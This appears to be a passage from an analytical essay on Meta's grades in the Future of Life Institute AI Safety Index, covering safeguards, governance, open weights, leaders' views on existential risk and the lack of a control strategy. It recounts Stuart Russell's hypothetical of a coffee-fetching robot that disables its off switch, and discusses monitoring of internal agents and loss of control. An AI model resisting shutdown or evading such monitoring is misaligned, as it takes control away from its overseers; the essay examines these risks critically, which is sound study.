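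Meta's published example of adequate biological safeguards is a model that gives safe responses at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time when someone is trying to defeat the safeguards. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of the questions in an attack. Meta says it may require more of more capable models and will keep researching stronger defences. Even so, this is a low minimum for a model that Meta considers safe to deploy only because of its safeguards.

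The panel's criticisms of oversight are better founded. Meta has improved on an anonymous leadership team by naming two responsible executives, but both belong to the organisation whose models they judge, and the Director of Alignment and Risk works under the Chief AI Officer. The board oversees compliance with product rules and regulations, but the framework gives it no vote on whether to deploy a model. An internal team periodically reviews Meta's risk management, but no outside auditor does. Meta leaves the final decision to executives, and Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's leadership have similar powers. But Anthropic has committed to third-party audits of its framework.

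Meta also promised staff a channel for reporting breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish, with protection against retaliation. All such reports would eventually reach the internal governance team and the same two executives, who would often be responsible for the breach.

The panel doubted that staff would feel free to use such a channel. It considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonably good, but marked the company down for "actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement", a contract that bars someone from criticising the company, and for other cases of suppressing dissent. This is a fair basis for a lower grade, because most of the evidence of risk from an unreleased model is inside the company, and outsiders depend on employees who are willing to speak.

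Meta got a D+ for information sharing, up from a zero in 2024, but the panel still found its disclosure weak and its stance on safety regulation adversarial. In April 2026 Meta committed to publishing a model spec, a description of how its models should behave, but it had not done so by 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

### How harm to children entered the grade

Current harms is the only domain in which Meta's grade was lower in July 2026 than in December 2024. The institute normally relies heavily on safety benchmarks in this domain, but Meta was the only one of the nine companies with no scores on any of the four sets. The panel had to judge it on the remaining five indicators, including a new one that covers serious incidents involving a company's AI products and how the company responded.

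Meta's entry on serious incidents concerns a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. In court filings unsealed in January 2026, the state alleged that Zuckerberg had personally approved minors' access to AI companions for romantic and sexual purposes, despite repeated warnings from Meta's own staff. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that the attorney general had cherry-picked documents to give an inaccurate picture. A jury later found that Meta had endangered children and misled consumers about how safe its platforms were. The penalty was $375 million, based on the maximum of $5,000 per violation. One reviewer cited the verdict and called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues".

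The allegation about chatbots clearly belongs under the incidents indicator. The verdict fits less well, because it was about Meta's platforms and the indicator is about AI products. Meta had also asked the court to exclude any mention of AI chatbots from the trial. The D- is weak evidence of how Meta would handle a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The case would bear on that question mainly if the state's account is correct, because Meta's chief executive would then have overruled staff who had warned of a danger.

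### Whether the Index penalises open weights

Mistral, which came last in July 2026, argues that the Index penalises companies for releasing open weights. The results only weakly support this. The three companies that fully released the weights of their best models, Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai, all scored below 0.9, but none of them had published a safety framework, which would have lowered their scores anyway. xAI kept its best model closed and still scored only 0.65.

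Only one of the 37 indicators directly concerns whether users can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. Another partly favours open release, because people who can run a model on their own machines can keep their data private. Reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator, so openness could still count for more than its share of the indicators.

Open weights explain part of Meta's poor result in 2024 but very little of its result in 2026. In 2024, the panel's main complaint about current harms was that anyone could strip the safeguards from Llama. Meta did not release Muse Spark's weights, and the institute recorded them as protected, yet Meta's grade for current harms still fell.

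Meta has not ruled out releasing future models openly. Its current framework requires it to assume that attackers would retrain an open model, and to test how capable the model could become by training it on dangerous subjects. These rules address a risk that critics said the 2025 framework largely ignored. They would also make it very hard to release a model like Muse Spark openly, because its risk is acceptable only with safeguards, and Meta would have to show that those safeguards survived retraining.

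### Muse Wonder

Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) announced two models on 12 October 2026, four months after the evidence cutoff for the July grades. Meta described them as its most capable to date, built to act as agents on personal and professional tasks. In Muse Wonder's model card, Meta said it could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, the same conclusion it had reached about Muse Spark.

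Meta's framework requires a full preparedness report when a release materially increases a model's capabilities in an area of catastrophic risk. The report must cover the test results, the safeguards, the evidence that they work and the reasons for deploying the model. Meta must publish it "in a timely manner" but has set no deadline. The July grades are based on Muse Spark and don't reflect how Meta tested the more powerful models that followed.

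## Meta leaders' dismissal of existential risk, and whether it bears on leading superintelligence

Until 2025, Meta's best-known leaders mostly dismissed existential risk from AI. Meta now says it is building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and the executive in charge has written about its dangers. The earlier dismissals still matter if they affected how Meta prepared for those dangers, which they probably did, although companies whose leaders accept the risk have not prepared well either.

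### LeCun's case and the replies to it

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, was the most outspoken of its leaders in dismissing existential risk. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it.

LeCun thought an intelligent machine would not necessarily want power, because the urge to dominate comes from human evolution rather than from intelligence. He expected engineers to build future systems with explicit goals and guardrails and to make them gradually safer, as they had done with aircraft. He also doubted that current methods would lead to human-level intelligence. The Future of Life Institute records that in 2024 he called worries about existential risk "complete B.S." He said people needed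 "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat before worrying about superintelligence.

Stuart Russell had already answered the point about motives in a public exchange with LeCun in 2019, arguing that a machine could resist being switched off without any urge to dominate. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 90% of the time. If it can disable the switch without penalty, it always succeeds. A robot that only maximises its chance of success will therefore disable the switch, however small the chance that someone would use it.

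LeCun replied that nobody clever enough to build such a machine would be foolish enough to give it that goal without safeguards. This is a fair answer to the example, which describes a perfect maximiser rather than a real system. But safety then depends entirely on the safeguards. Aircraft engineers could learn from each crash and fix the fault, but Bengio and Tegmark fear that a failure with superintelligence might leave nobody able to do so.

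LeCun may still be right that current methods will not produce superintelligence. But his comparison with a house cat is a poor guide to danger, because a system can evidently do serious damage while lacking abilities that a cat has. The Future of Life Institute notes that by mid-2026, Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working attacks for them without human guidance.

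These are replies to LeCun's arguments about AI. They do not show that Meta is unfit to build AI, since a company can guard against a risk even if it employs a scientist who is wrong about it.

### Zuckerberg's position

Zuckerberg's views matter more than LeCun's because Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that concern about bioweapons made "a lot of sense", and that he lay awake worrying about an untrustworthy government or company with very powerful AI. But he described deception by AI systems as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said Meta focused more on the risks it could see today. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the discussion of existential risk to a "moral panic".

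In a letter titled "Personal Superintelligence", published on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was now in sight. He said Meta wanted to give everyone their own, to use for their own goals, instead of having it run centrally to automate work. He acknowledged that it would raise new safety concerns and said Meta would have to be "rigorous about mitigating these risks" and careful about which models it released openly.

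That was a real change from his essay a year earlier, in which he had presented open release as the safer course. But Zuckerberg did not say what the new dangers were or how Meta would control a superintelligence. Meta's leaders could reasonably put off planning for superintelligence while they thought it was remote, but not once their chief executive had announced in the letter that it was near and that Meta would build it.

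### Wang's record

In June 2025, Meta recruited Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, as its Chief AI Officer, and he leads Meta Superintelligence Labs. Three months earlier, he had published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. They called superintelligence "inescapably a matter of national security" and warned that rogue actors could use it to engineer bioweapons or hack critical infrastructure. They also proposed that states deter reckless bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them.

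Wang has said less about catastrophe since joining Meta. According to the Future of Life Institute, he argued in early 2026 that because a personal AI will know its users intimately, they will not choose Meta's unless the company acts responsibly. This gives Meta a good reason to protect privacy, but a weaker one to guard against loss of control, which customers could not foresee and so could not punish in advance. He has also urged people to "take superintelligence seriously" and rethink their other assumptions around it, but this advice is about how far AI will advance, and someone with no concern for safety could also give it.

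LeCun announced his departure in November 2025. In its July 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute removed his statements from the evidence on Meta and reported "increasing emphasis on catastrophic risks" since the change of leadership, citing Wang's remarks and Meta's new safety framework. But it still described Zuckerberg and LeCun as the strongest opponents of existential risk concerns among major companies' leaders.

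### The argument about fitness to lead

The argument that these dismissals make Meta unfit to lead the development of superintelligence goes as follows:

1. Controlling superintelligence requires people to look for dangers that nobody has yet seen.
2. Leaders who deny a danger will not pay for that search, or act on what it finds.
3. Meta's leaders have denied the danger.
4. Meta should therefore not lead.

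LeCun would have rejected the first premise, since he expected engineers to find and fix problems as they went. But one can accept the premise without being sure he was wrong, because it is worth searching for problems beforehand if there is even a modest chance that the first serious failure would be irreversible.

The claim that Meta's leaders dismiss existential risk has become weaker. LeCun, who led research rather than products, has left. Much of what he said was also about whether current methods would work, not whether superintelligence would be safe. But he did argue that people would be able to control superintelligence, and Zuckerberg, who had called deception theoretical, still has the final say. It is inaccurate to say that Meta's present leaders deny the danger, because they acknowledged it in Zuckerberg's letter and Wang's paper. But they have not explained how they would deal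 with the part that critics worry about most.

The remaining claim is that leaders' beliefs determine whether a company looks for danger. The institute uses a version of this claim in the Index, where one indicator is whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, because it considers that willingness to do so "indicates a precautionary approach". The table roughly tests the claim with the institute's own evidence. It compares leaders' public positions with the number of safety publications on extreme risks that the institute counted from 2023 to May 2026, and with the Existential Safety grades of July 2026.

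| Company | Leaders' public position | Safety publications | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei often warns of catastrophe and puts its probability at about 25% | 46 | D+ |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman has warned of extinction but has become more optimistic | 28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis often warns of extreme risks, but Google's chief executive does not | 40 | D |
| Meta | Mostly dismissive until 2025, more concerned since | 9 | F |
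| xAI | Elon Musk has warned of existential risk since 2014 | 0 | F |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch calls such warnings "distraction tactics" | 0 | F |

xAI is the clearest evidence that accepting the risk is not enough. Musk told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", yet the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company. This does not refute the argument, which says only that denial prevents the search. A counterexample would be a company that looked hard for dangers its leaders dismissed, and neither Meta nor Mistral was one.

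### What the leaders' views changed at Meta

The best evidence that Meta leaders' beliefs mattered is which risks the company studied. Zuckerberg took the risk of bioweapons seriously, and Meta ran trials on that risk and included it in its 2025 framework. He treated deception as theoretical, and the framework set no threshold for loss of control. Meta added one in April 2026, after Wang had taken charge.

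Wang's arrival may not fully explain why Meta added loss of control to its framework. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so Meta might have added it without him. Meta's earlier priorities are harder to attribute to legal pressure, because Meta chose them when no such deadline was close.

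Meta's research output fits the argument less well. Meta had no qualifying publications in 2023, five in 2024, one in 2025 and three in the first five months of 2026. Its highest total so far came in 2024, when LeCun and Zuckerberg were both publicly dismissive, so its output does not simply follow its leaders' statements. The numbers are also too small to show a trend. But Meta has consistently published far less than the three leading companies. In the same five months of 2026, Anthropic had eight publications, Google DeepMind seven and OpenAI five.

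The count covers research on subjects such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and human oversight of AI systems that outperform people, but not research on hallucinations or on making models more capable. It does not measure quality. Meta could also have done useful work that it did not publish, though outside researchers cannot check or build on such work.

Meta's lobbying is weak evidence of how its leaders' beliefs about existential risk affect the company's conduct. Meta lobbied against two AI safety bills, California's SB 1047 and, through groups it belonged to, New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also opposed SB 1047, although their chief executives, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Commercial interest is enough to explain all three companies' opposition.

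Meta's lobbying also did not clearly change when its leaders did. In May 2026, a trade association that includes Meta and Google opposed Illinois's SB 315, a frontier AI safety bill that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. The association's position may not have been Meta's, but Meta did not publicly support the bill.

The leaders' statements had a more direct effect on Meta's grade for information sharing. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Meta 0.85, the lowest score of eight companies, and attributed the score to the leaders' dismissal of existential risk and to Meta's lobbying. The grade rose from a D- to a D+ in July 2026. By then the institute had dropped LeCun's remarks and Meta had returned the institute's survey, so some of the rise probably came from changes in Meta's staff and in its dealings with the institute rather than from better disclosure about its models.

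### Why Existential Safety stayed at F

Meta has received an F for Existential Safety in all four editions of the Index. In December 2024, Meta scored 0.17 and had neither a plan for controlling very advanced AI nor research on the problem.

Meta's first safety framework did not fill that gap. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Meta another F. OpenAI also got an F, while Anthropic got a D and Google DeepMind a D-. The institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) described a "striking lack of commitment" across the industry, above all on loss of control.

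In December 2025, Meta scored 0.33. The panel said Meta had no commitments on monitoring and controlling its own models, and no evidence of more than minimal investment in safety research. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI among the companies with some of the worst grades possible. That was accurate, but five of the eight companies got an F and none scored above a D.

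By July 2026, Meta had a new framework that covered loss of control. Meta also promised to assess regularly whether its internal use of models could lead to catastrophe and to send authorities a summary "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute still found no existential safety strategy. When asked in the survey whether it had a plan to keep artificial general intelligence controllable, safe and beneficial, Meta answered yes and linked to the framework.

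That answer is inadequate because the framework explains when Meta will test a model and add safeguards, but not how it would control a system much more capable than its staff. But Anthropic gave a similar answer, pointing to its own compliance framework. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had "no explicit safety strategy". They scored higher only because they had done more research and supported outside researchers more.

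Two of the domain's four indicators cover that work, and Meta is weak on both. Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year for outside safety research, and OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a similar fund set up by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic pays and mentors outside researchers through a fellowship. Meta has no comparable funding or mentoring programme, though it gave outside testers early access to versions of Muse Spark. Matching Google DeepMind's fund would cost very little for a company of Meta's size.

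Meta also lost one advantage when it stopped releasing its best model openly. In December 2025, the institute had credited Meta's published weights with supporting outside research, because anyone could study the models in depth. Two reviewers had questioned whether that benefit outweighed the danger of releasing them. Keeping Muse Spark closed reduced the danger, but Meta did not set up a research programme to replace the access that outsiders lost.

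Another indicator covers how companies watch for misbehaviour by their own models. OpenAI runs an AI monitor that reads the full conversations of its internal coding agents, including their reasoning, and alerts staff to suspicious actions. Meta promises internal risk reports that draw on monitoring, but the institute noted that Meta did not tie these reports directly to misaligned models.

Even so, the F looks slightly harsh. On the institute's scale, a D means a weak strategy with "vague or incomplete plans for alignment and control", which fits Meta's 2026 framework reasonably well. An F means that a company has no credible strategy, or that its strategy lacks safeguards or increases the risk. The July 2026 report gives only letter grades for each domain, so Meta may have improved on its earlier score of 0.33 without changing its grade.

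### Whether anyone else is fit to lead

Some researchers who criticise Meta are nearly as critical of the companies ahead of it. When the first Index came out, Russell said in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter that nothing the companies were doing provided "any kind of quantitative guarantee of safety". He doubted such guarantees were possible with current methods. In July 2026, the institute still found no public plan at any of the nine companies that put a number on the risk of losing control.

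According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Tegmark said that month that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff" and accused them of racing to build superintelligence despite acknowledging its great risks. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards AI that improves itself, at the risk of an irreversible loss of control. The institute also concluded that what leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say is an unreliable guide to what their companies do. The same caution should apply to Wang's more reassuring statements at Meta.

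The fitness argument is therefore only a reason to prefer Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to Meta if one of the four is going to lead. Each of the three has published three to five times as much research on extreme risks as Meta and does more to help outsiders find what it has missed, but this does not show that any of them is ready to build superintelligence. The comparison depends on Meta's record, so it would hold even if LeCun had never commented on existential risk.
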